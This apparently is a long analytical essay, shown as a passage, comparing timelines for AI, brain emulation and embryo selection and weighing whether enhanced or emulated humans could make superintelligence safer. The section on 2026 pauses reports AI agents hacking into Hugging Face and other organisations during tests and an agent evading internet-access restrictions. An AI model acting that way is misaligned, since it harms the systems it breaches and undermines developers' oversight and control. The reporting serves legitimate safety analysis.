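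Schons calls his figures for the mouse and the human optimistic. He says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50, at ten times the cost, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s. The Allen Institute says only that it is "likely a few decades away". The neuroscientists in the 2025 survey gave a median date of around 2045 for emulating even a worm, more than ten years after Schons expects a fly or a fish. If nobody has a convincing small-brain emulation by 2034, his later dates will look much too early.

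Emulation comes first in one pairing in the table, where Schons's optimistic date is slightly earlier than the expert median for AI. But that pairing combines an optimist's forecast for emulation with more cautious forecasts for AI. If AI research dragged on until 2050, the tools for tracing neurons would also be weaker, so Schons's date would probably slip too.

The expert median of 2050 leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. The experts' median estimate of the chance that most of their panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so on the slow view there is roughly a 60% chance that 2050 passes without AGI. (Combining medians from a survey in this way is only approximate.)

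These dates are all for milestones short of superintelligence. An AI that outperforms the best researchers would be much closer to superintelligence than a generic emulated brain or a child selected for intelligence, so AI's lead is probably larger than the gaps between the dates.

### Is AI really moving that fast?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's recent charts show the horizon doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold each year.

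*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for the fast forecasts because companies train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and a computer cannot check the choice of a new research direction in the same way.

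In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Above 30 minutes, the usual assumption that equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty holds fairly well, so the finding casts less doubt on the recent trend than on the earlier one.

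The second trend comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company, examining internal data and interviewing staff. They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

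Lifland and colleagues base their new forecast largely on this finding. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

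Those reports of productivity are the weakest of the measured trends. In surveys that the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic employees estimated that AI multiplied their coding speed by 1.25 in September 2025 and by 4 the following spring. By October 2026, in informal polls, users of the best internal model put their overall productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. The groups and questions differed, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Even if the twelvefold figure is right, the company's models improved only about twice as fast, so gains in employees' output evidently lead to much smaller gains in progress.

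There are good reasons to doubt 2027 in particular. Most of the extrapolations rely on the same METR investigation or on Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent confirmation of one another. Outsiders also cannot check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The acceleration is also hard to see from released models alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models are consistent with a single jump and otherwise steady progress, and that only the unreleased models rule this out.

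The forecasts have also been unstable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave Eli Lifland's median for an "automated coder" as mid-2030 and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's as mid-2028. An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software, which is a lower bar than taking over research. In August the group judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November it judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, and Lifland had moved his median for AI taking over research from about 2030 to 2027. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large. Lifland's median could move back after the next report.

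Other close observers make similar but not identical forecasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

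Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the whole group is extrapolating from the wrong data. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their employees' work, where tasks are messier than in tests. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is the best argument for later dates, since the fast forecasts are about real research. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR reported the acceleration.

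However, forecasters who expected slow progress have a worse record than those who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that the leaders' predictions for the next six months would have done well if they had been given six to 18 months to come true. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, and the slow forecasters might still be right about a later slowdown. Still, the evidence favours the earlier half of the range from 2027 to 2050, though it doesn't point firmly to any one year.

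### An embryo chosen in December 2026

If a couple selects an embryo for intelligence in December 2026, the child will be born around September 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Researchers are usually still finishing a doctorate at that age, so 2052 is an early date for the first useful results.

The fast forecasts have AI taking over AI research at about the time the child is born. Metaculus's date for general AI falls when the child is five. The timing is close only on the slow view, where the expert median falls about two years before the child turns 25. A prodigy who was contributing to research by 18 would be doing so in 2045, before that median, but very few research careers begin so early.

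Although the two dates are close, the effects would differ. The selected children would probably gain between 2 and 7 IQ points, as earlier calculations found. Only children whose parents used IVF and chose this kind of selection would benefit, and not all of them would become scientists. The AI would by definition outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its owners could run many copies as soon as it was ready.

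With stronger genetic methods, the first children would be born later. Metaculus forecasts the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm in 2033. If laboratories could begin ten cycles of iterated embryo selection that year and every cycle worked, they would implant the final embryos in 2038, and the children would turn 25 in about 2064. Editing hundreds of variants in an embryo might take less preparation than ten cycles, but the child would still take 25 years to grow up.

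More parents could start selecting embryos tomorrow, and research could make the predictions more accurate, but the children still wouldn't be old enough to contribute before 2052. For genetic enhancement to contribute before AI arrives, the children would have had to be born around 2000 under the fast AI forecasts, or would have to be born now under the slow one.

### What AI could bring soon after itself

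If AI comes first, it could greatly speed up the other routes, except where their pace depends on chemistry or biological growth. For example, it could work out which genetic variants cause differences in intelligence, or design a better carrier for gene editors.

A rough calculation published in 2026 puts the delay between AGI and the first human emulation at a year or more. One author made it, with an AI model's help, so it is better as a guide to the slow steps than as a forecast. It assumes that AI removes every bottleneck in thinking and software, which is more than the usual definition of AGI requires. Three kinds of physical work remain:

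1. **Learning how synapses change.** Neurons grown from stem cells for these experiments need one to three months to mature. Examining a neuron's molecules destroys it, so each one shows the result of only one experiment at one moment.
2. **Testing on animals.** A team would want to scan and emulate at least one whole mouse before risking a human brain. With an optimistic two months for each attempt, a few attempts take most of a year.
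3. **Scanning the human brain.** Technicians would divide it into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre. Each block takes four or five days to embed in gel, expand and stain, mostly spent waiting for reactions to finish. Blocks can go through in parallel, and 16,000 fast microscopes of a kind nobody has yet built could image them in a year. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but the chemistry alone still takes several weeks.

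The steps mostly have to happen in order, because a mouse emulation tests the synapse rules and scanning a human brain would be wasteful until that emulation works. Together they would take about six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but more than twelve months is more realistic. A cautious team might also want to test on monkeys, and it would need to run an emulation for a long time to find out whether its personality drifts.

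The delay could well be longer. As Schons points out, any of dozens of dependent steps can fail, and much of the work depends on skills that people learn over years in the lab. Robots might acquire those skills quickly once AI is good enough, but somebody would have to build them first. A year is therefore close to the shortest plausible delay. The delay could be many years if the owners of powerful AI have little interest in emulation, since they would already have a mind that runs on a computer.

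Some forms of enhancement could follow AGI sooner than others. AI might produce a much better polygenic score for embryo selection within months, but a selected embryo would still take about 26 years to become a young researcher. If AGI arrived in 2028, the first children to benefit would reach 25 in about 2054. A treatment for adults could arrive sooner, but developers would have to show that it works in cells and animals, then monitor human volunteers long enough to detect harms that develop slowly. Better AI might reduce the number of failed attempts, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes two years to appear.

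### What would reverse the order

AI progress would have to slow sharply, and for a long time, for embryo selection to get there first. Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs ten more doublings of METR's time horizon before it can do research unaided. That is a thousandfold increase, from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take about eight years of full-time work. At the current four months per doubling, it would take a little over three years. At one doubling a year, it would take until 2036, when a child from an embryo chosen now would be nine. For AI to reach that point only after the child turned 25, each doubling would have to take more than two and a half years, nearly eight times as long as now.

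However, progress may not slow smoothly. AI might keep improving at checkable work but fail to acquire the judgement that research requires, so the time horizon could keep rising without AI reaching the milestone. METR's results on judgement suggest that this is possible. If models still cannot design a useful evaluation after several more years of rapid gains elsewhere, this kind of stall will look much more likely.

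Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. It could not realistically arrive before AGI on the fast forecasts, because no trial of a new brain treatment could finish by 2027, but it might on the slow forecast. One laboratory manager expected that proving adult gene editing in mice would take 10 to 20 years. On that estimate, the mouse work would finish between 2036 and 2046, and human trials would take several more years. If they succeeded, smarter scientists would be at work before AGI on the slow forecast, though none of them would be a superintelligence.

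A moratorium, an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, could let another route arrive first. It would need to last about two decades for emulation, assuming Schons's optimistic date, about 25 years for selected children, and nearly 40 for the products of iterated selection. For emulation, it would also have to exempt brain research and the computers used for it. That exemption is not guaranteed, because a human emulation would itself need a large data centre.

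### What the 2026 pauses show

In 2026 AI companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons, which is the closest thing to evidence about a moratorium. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests that its staff had set up wrongly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company reported halting outside tests of hacking ability and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

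OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training evaded restrictions on its internet access, the company announced that it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. It also withdrew a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. These decisions delayed products and presumably cost money, so they show that a company will stop when its own systems misbehave in a way it cannot ignore.

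Capability development soon continued. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures but released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model it pitched as nearly as good as the existing Astra. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects press reports that by late October the company had begun training its frontier models without access to the live internet. According to *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November.

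Anthropic's case gives even less reason to hope that calls for restraint will slow AI. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR was inside the company at the time, collecting the data that showed development running at about twice its earlier speed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. This suggests that voluntary restraint has little effect on pace while competitors keep going. It does not prove that Amodei was insincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone.

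A moratorium would need governments to enforce it, and their support is doubtful. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of Amodei's call, and President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as opponents. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September relies on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

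The pauses are weak evidence that a moratorium will happen, because companies chose when to start them, what to include and when to stop, and the ones with known lengths lasted only weeks. The pauses make a moratorium somewhat easier to imagine, since they show that large training runs can stop and restart without ruining the developer. A serious accident could also persuade governments that now oppose a halt to support one. Even then, the halt would have to hold in every country able to train frontier models, and last through perhaps five American presidential elections, before an emulated brain or a selected child could overtake AI.

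## Would more intelligent people make the arrival of superintelligent AI safer?

More intelligent people might make it safer, but only if AI were delayed for long enough. An enhanced child would take about 25 years to become a researcher and would then need time to do useful work, so AI development would have to stop for perhaps 35 years. If AI keeps its present lead, nearly all the help will come too late. Even with enough time, more intelligent people might do more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

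### Bostrom's case for enhancing people first

In 2014 Bostrom urged people to work on what he called the control problem, which is how to ensure that superintelligent agents would be safe and beneficial. Most researchers now speak of alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue goals that are good for people, even once it is too powerful for anyone to correct. In The Conversation he wrote that the builders of the first human-level AI should understand what they are doing, ideally well enough to prove theorems about how it will behave as it becomes more intelligent. He disliked methods that could succeed without that understanding, such as copying parts of the brain's design or running simulated evolution on enormous computers. More intelligent builders would presumably be more likely to understand a system before they switched it on.

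He did not rely on IQ alone. He wanted genetic enhancement to go together with better institutions, which would improve people's collective wisdom.

Cognitive enhancement would help people solve the control problem, but it is also a path to superintelligence, and smarter computer scientists would build superintelligence sooner. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, therefore lists enhancement on both sides of a principle Bostrom called differential technological development, which is to slow down technologies that raise the risk of human extinction and speed up those that lower it. Bostrom thought the help with the control problem outweighed the added risk, even if AI came earlier as a result.

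### A shorter wait and a safer transition

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks makes the drawback of an earlier arrival look less serious. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain condition, so it builds up over time. *State vs. step risk*, an EA Forum reference entry, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The creation of superintelligent AI is perhaps the clearest example, and postponing it does not make it safer unless people use the extra time well.

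As an example with invented numbers, suppose that superintelligent AI would arrive in 50 years without enhancement and in 40 years with it. Other catastrophes, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year. The arrival of superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of doing so, which more intelligent people would reduce to 15%.

| | Without enhancement | With enhancement |
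|---|---|---|
| Wait for superintelligent AI | 50 years | 40 years |
| Chance of surviving the wait | 0.999^50 = 95.1% | 0.999^40 = 96.1% |
| Chance of surviving the transition | 80% | 85% |
| Chance of surviving both | 76% | 82% |

Enhancement improves the odds by about 6 percentage points, and less than one point of that comes from the shorter wait. If enhancement raised the risk of the transition from 20% to 21%, it would do more harm than good. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether more intelligent people would handle the transition better.

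Someone who thinks that other catastrophes are more likely has a stronger reason to hurry. If such catastrophes had a 1% chance of happening each year, a shorter wait would be worthwhile even if it raised the risk of the transition to nearly 28%. Bostrom thought these background risks were low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, from the reading group on his book, reports an objection based on the absence of visible alien civilisations. With so many stars, something must stop nearly all civilisations from spreading through space. It is unlikely to be a rogue superintelligence, because that would spread just as visibly as its makers. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, it is probably some other danger, and may well come before AI. A commenter replied that the known dangers, even combined, look far too small to stop nearly every civilisation, which suggests that the obstacle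 is behind us. The absence of visible aliens is very indirect evidence about the risks of the next 50 years, so it shouldn't change our estimate of them much.

A shorter wait also leaves less time to prepare. The example leaves this out by assuming that the transition becomes safer overall, but the risk could rise if enhancement speeds up AI more than it speeds up safety work. The example also assumes that enhanced people have decades to grow up and contribute, so the two columns would be identical if AI arrived in 2028.

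### Halting AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to shut down the development of frontier AI to allow more time for solving alignment. They then want society to invest in making some researchers smarter so that they can solve it. They make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider enhancement the most promising of several possible uses of the time after a halt.

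Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment is solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell whether they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists. Nuclear physics makes it possible to turn lead into gold, but generations of alchemists could not tell the difference between knowing how to do it and having a clever theory that doesn't work. Chemists could make such mistakes and learn from them, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious mistake with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

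AI companies hope to have AI do much of the alignment work. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous. Its developers could not train it on known correct answers, because nobody has any, and could not check whether its proposal was safe. METR's finding that current models are weakest at tasks requiring judgement gives this objection some support, but it does not show that the difficulty will last or that no useful alignment work can be checked.

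Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, correct their own biases, and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. Einstein himself worked out general relativity from a few hints in the evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this a modest enhancement, and it is modest compared with superintelligence. The researchers would only need to be intelligent enough to work out how to design a safe superintelligence. They would not have to become superintelligent, or keep their values intact while their minds grew a million times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have ordinary human motives because their brains and emotions would be nearly the same as everyone else's. They think an AI trained to sound human lacks this similarity to us.

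They accept that a group with this much responsibility might disagree, follow bad incentives or try to seize power. They think these problems are manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. A gradual increase would presumably give colleagues a chance to notice a change in someone's character.

The enhancement they describe is far greater than the 2 to 7 IQ points that embryo selection might now add. It would require iterated embryo selection, large-scale gene editing or a method for adults that nobody has yet found.

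More intelligence also may not cure overconfidence. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that students with higher cognitive ability were no better at seeing their own biases. If anything, they were slightly more likely to think they were less biased than other people. The students were all within the normal range of ability. People far above it might differ, but the trend gives no reason to expect that.

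Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan cannot work while AI development continues. It needs many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, and will not protect anyone from a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They ask people who dislike enhancement to support a halt to AI development anyway and argue about the rest of the plan later.

### Would enhanced people build AI faster?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has asked whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make extinction more likely by adding more people capable of building dangerous AI. He works on the technology and expects to continue, but he made a serious attempt to argue against it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives the reasons in favour, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the reasons against (X-risk is short for existential risk). He considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points available to everyone, because he thinks restricting them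 to good people would be impractical and wrong. He also assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first.

Benson-Tilsen's simplest argument in favour is the reversal test, which comes from earlier work by Bostrom. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He admits this is not a proof.

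A further argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to build a working reactor, and easier to make a destructive AI than a beneficial one. If the first failure is fatal, people cannot learn by trial and error, so they have to understand the problem in advance. Greater intelligence should therefore help those trying to build a safe AI more than those who will accept any powerful one.

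He also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. If most of the world's most capable people said that AGI must not be built, others would find it harder to carry on. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. But in 2026, the people who run AI companies are already very capable and know the arguments. Competition keeps them building, and higher IQs would not remove that competition.

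One argument against enhancement is that it would help AI research more than AI regulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhanced people would contribute most to blue-sky work on new kinds of AI, where progress depends on difficult ideas. Governments would struggle to detect this work because it needs only ordinary computers. Enhancement would do less directly for the huge training runs that scale up proven methods, but the companies behind them have the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. Regulation would gain least because it depends on explaining the danger, negotiating and giving people time to change their minds, and most of the people involved would not be enhanced.

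Alignment might also gain less from more intelligent researchers than other AI research does. Someone trying to make AI more capable can test many ideas, see which work and combine them. Benson-Tilsen argues that the most important alignment problems appear only in systems that are already dangerous, so researchers learn less from experiments. Progress often means learning why an approach cannot work, and each researcher has to absorb those lessons before contributing usefully, which makes the work hard to divide. MIRI made the same point in 2013, and concluded that it was unclear whether iterated embryo selection would help or harm the prospects for safe AI.

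If this is right, the size of the gain matters as well as its average effect. Alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinarily able people, while ordinary AI research would also benefit from many people who were somewhat more able. Embryo selection in its present form would produce many somewhat more able people but few extraordinarily able ones.

Speeding up AGI and alignment research equally would not change which finished first. Suppose that building AGI would take ten years and solving alignment would take 20. If enhanced researchers made both go twice as fast, AGI would take five years and alignment ten. For alignment to come first in this example, enhancement would have to speed it up more than twice as much as AGI. If a moratorium held AGI back, any speedup in alignment work would help. Benson-Tilsen's worries about equal acceleration are therefore strongest without a moratorium,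 and in that case Yudkowsky and Soares would not use enhancement at all.

Benson-Tilsen also describes social dangers. A group of exceptionally intelligent people might trust one another too much and all make the same mistake, or persuade everyone else to trust them. A conflict over who should have access to enhancement could distract governments from AI. A sudden change could also weaken institutions, which have adapted to people as they are. The present level of intelligence might therefore be safest because society is used to it, which gives an answer to the reversal test.

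His most general reply is that solving these problems would take intelligence. If society steers clever people into dangerous work, it needs good ideas about how to change that. But the enhanced people would enter the society before anyone had changed it, and might make it worse.

A commenter on the essay argued that good judgement about what matters most has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. By the commenter's estimate, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (others in the discussion thought the number was lower), yet almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because almost nobody of any IQ works on the problem. A more informative test would be whether highly intelligent people are more likely than others to work on AI safety, and how much more likely they are to work on making AI more capable. A reply suggested that such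 judgement needs both intelligence and other, rarer traits. If so, raising intelligence on a large scale would produce more people with all of these traits, and many more with only the intelligence.

### Better motives as well as better minds

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have a similar worry about weapons. They argue that a large population will always include a few people who want to do terrible harm, and that cognitive enhancement would make it easier for them to develop and use nuclear or biological weapons. They conclude that society should not pursue cognitive enhancement without also pursuing moral enhancement, meaning drugs or other biological methods that strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. They admit that making moral enhancement strong enough would require major scientific advances.

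John Harris, another philosopher, replied that people would die during the wait for those advances, because enhanced scientists might find treatments for diseases that kill millions. Other critics argue that moral and cognitive enhancement overlap, since acting well often requires careful reasoning. On that view, raising intelligence would improve behaviour somewhat, though people can also use careful reasoning to do harm, as when they plan a poisoning.

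Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready would delay moral enhancement too, because cognitive enhancement could help scientists make the major advances that moral enhancement still needs. They propose giving cognitive enhancement first to the scientists who work on moral enhancement, under careful regulation. Once those scientists had a safe and effective method, anyone could have moral enhancement, and anyone who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first.

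This might work for a drug or an implant, which a regulator could offer to chosen adults, but not for embryo selection, because nobody knows what career the child will choose. Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that enhanced researchers be visibly altruistic has the same problem, because the genetic methods most likely to produce very large gains work only before birth, when there is no character to observe. An institution could wait 25 years and hire only the most altruistic of the enhanced adults, but those it turned away would be just as intelligent and free to work elsewhere.

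Persson and Savulescu's argument also needs adjusting before it applies to AI. A biological attack usually requires someone who wants to cause harm, whereas a well-meaning team could build a dangerous AI through overconfidence or fear of a competitor. More altruism would only partly prevent this. Benson-Tilsen uses the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly acquires an adult's strength. The child would do little damage with an adult's self-control, but a great deal without it. No laboratory can reliably improve people's motives or self-control at the scale these plans need.

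### How long could a moratorium last?

The most detailed recent plan for slowing AI would not leave enough time for children from selected embryos to become researchers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be 12 or 13 in 2040. The delay is not meant to give enhanced researchers time to grow up, and it is not a halt in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

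A moratorium also creates a state risk, because in any year a government might withdraw or a secret project might succeed. The table shows how quickly a small annual chance of collapse adds up. It assumes ten years of research after the enhanced children turn 25, which is fairly short for a plan that may need decades.

| Chance of collapse each year | Lasts 10 years, as in *AI 2040* | Lasts 35 years, for children selected now | Lasts 50 years, for iterated selection |
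|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 34% | 22% |
| 5% | 60% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 3% | 0.5% |

Arms control is a rough comparison. The treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences lasted 30 years, and the one banning their intermediate-range missiles lasted 31. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Large data centres are easier to find than a biological laboratory, but a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a missile. The politics are also unpromising, as Amodei observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026.

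Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is the top priority, but writes in *New cause area* that "in the long run, you still need an out". A pause only postpones the danger if alignment is no closer to being solved when it ends. If enhancement is the way out, he argues, getting it a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

His 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon concedes that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but he does not think anyone should be confident that it will. In his example, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and would be fatal if it came before enhanced people had made the world safe. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and the chance of reaching year 50 is about 8%. Making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore raise the chance of survival by about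 5 percentage points. With a 10% annual chance of AGI, the gain falls to about 1 point.

Even 1% is a lot if the alternative is extinction. But the example assumes that enhancement will succeed, and that work done now can bring success forward by ten years. The result also depends heavily on the forecast. A 30% annual chance of AGI makes it more likely than not within two years, and leaves less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching year 40 without it. Someone who gave the fast forecasts a 90% chance of being right, and Benson-Tilsen's 5% rate a 10% chance, would still get a benefit of about half a percentage point. That might justify some funding for enhancement research as a hedge, but not relying on it.

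The argument for enhancement as a safety measure therefore depends most on how long AI development can be delayed. Doubts about motives and about which research would benefit matter only if enhanced people have time to act. A natural stall in AI research could provide that time without a treaty, but one good idea might end the stall, and enhanced researchers would be unusually likely to have it.

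## Could emulated people compete with AI systems, or make them safer?

Emulation seems to avoid both the long wait for enhanced children to grow up and the uncertainty about their characters. A team could scan an adult with a long record of good judgement and run many copies of that person during the most dangerous months of AI development. The copies would have human values from the start. In a more ambitious plan, they would gradually improve their own minds until one became a superintelligence that still cared about people.

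If AI stays ahead, emulated people probably won't be able to compete with it or make it safer. They would arrive too late, and each would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run. Building emulations makes more sense if governments pause AI development for long enough to finish them, but the brain research could then help somebody build a dangerous AI instead.

### What an hour of emulated work would cost

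*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, gives the most detailed cost estimate and is also the source of the estimated one-year delay between AGI and the first human emulation. Its author relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude for the calculations and writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the details of the cost estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but several inputs are guesses.

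In the memo's central case, one emulation needs about 20,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI. Renting each chip costs about $2 an hour:

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

At five times human speed, an hour of computing would produce five hours of work, so each hour of work would cost $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 times as expensive at that speed and 200 times as expensive at human speed. It compares even worse with AI. One copy of a frontier model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, so the hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. The world's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2026, equivalent to about 40 million H100s, could run only 2,000 emulations.

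On clusters of present-day chips, emulations would also be much slower than Bostrom's engineer, who thinks a million times faster than the original. The simulation recalculates every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must exchange results before any of them can start the next step. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. Purpose-built hardware might be faster.

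### How far the cost could fall

The estimate starts from a fairly detailed model that divides each neuron into five compartments. Simulating 86 billion such neurons and their 170 trillion synapses takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of which are for the synapses. If the software updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, moving the data fast enough would take 400,000 to a million chips.

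Nearly all those updates would change nothing, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. Programmers could instead update a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which the memo's author expects to make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster. After that, the number of chips depends mainly on memory:

chips = memory needed for all the synapses ÷ memory per chip

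An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing the wiring, strength and learning state of every synapse takes about 3.5 million gigabytes, or roughly 40,000 chips. To reduce that to 20,000, programmers would also have to delete many of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work properly without them.

| Assumption | Chips per emulation | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
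|---|---|---|
| Software updates every synapse at every step | 400,000–1,000,000 | $800,000–2 million |
| Software updates synapses only when signals arrive | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Programmers also delete many weak synapses | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Programmers delete most synapses | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| A compressed version matches a $200-an-hour worker | 100 | $200 |

Simpler neuron models would therefore save less than one might expect, because the chips would still have to store the synapses. But if faithful learning required storing ten times as much information per synapse, the emulation would need about ten times as many chips.

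The last row depends on distillation, which means training a smaller artificial network to imitate a larger system. The memo cites researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. That is several hundred times less than the emulation would need even after the other savings. Memory would have to shrink too. A hundred chips hold 8,000 gigabytes, or less than half a bit per synapse, so the network would have to represent the person far more compactly than a list of synapses does.

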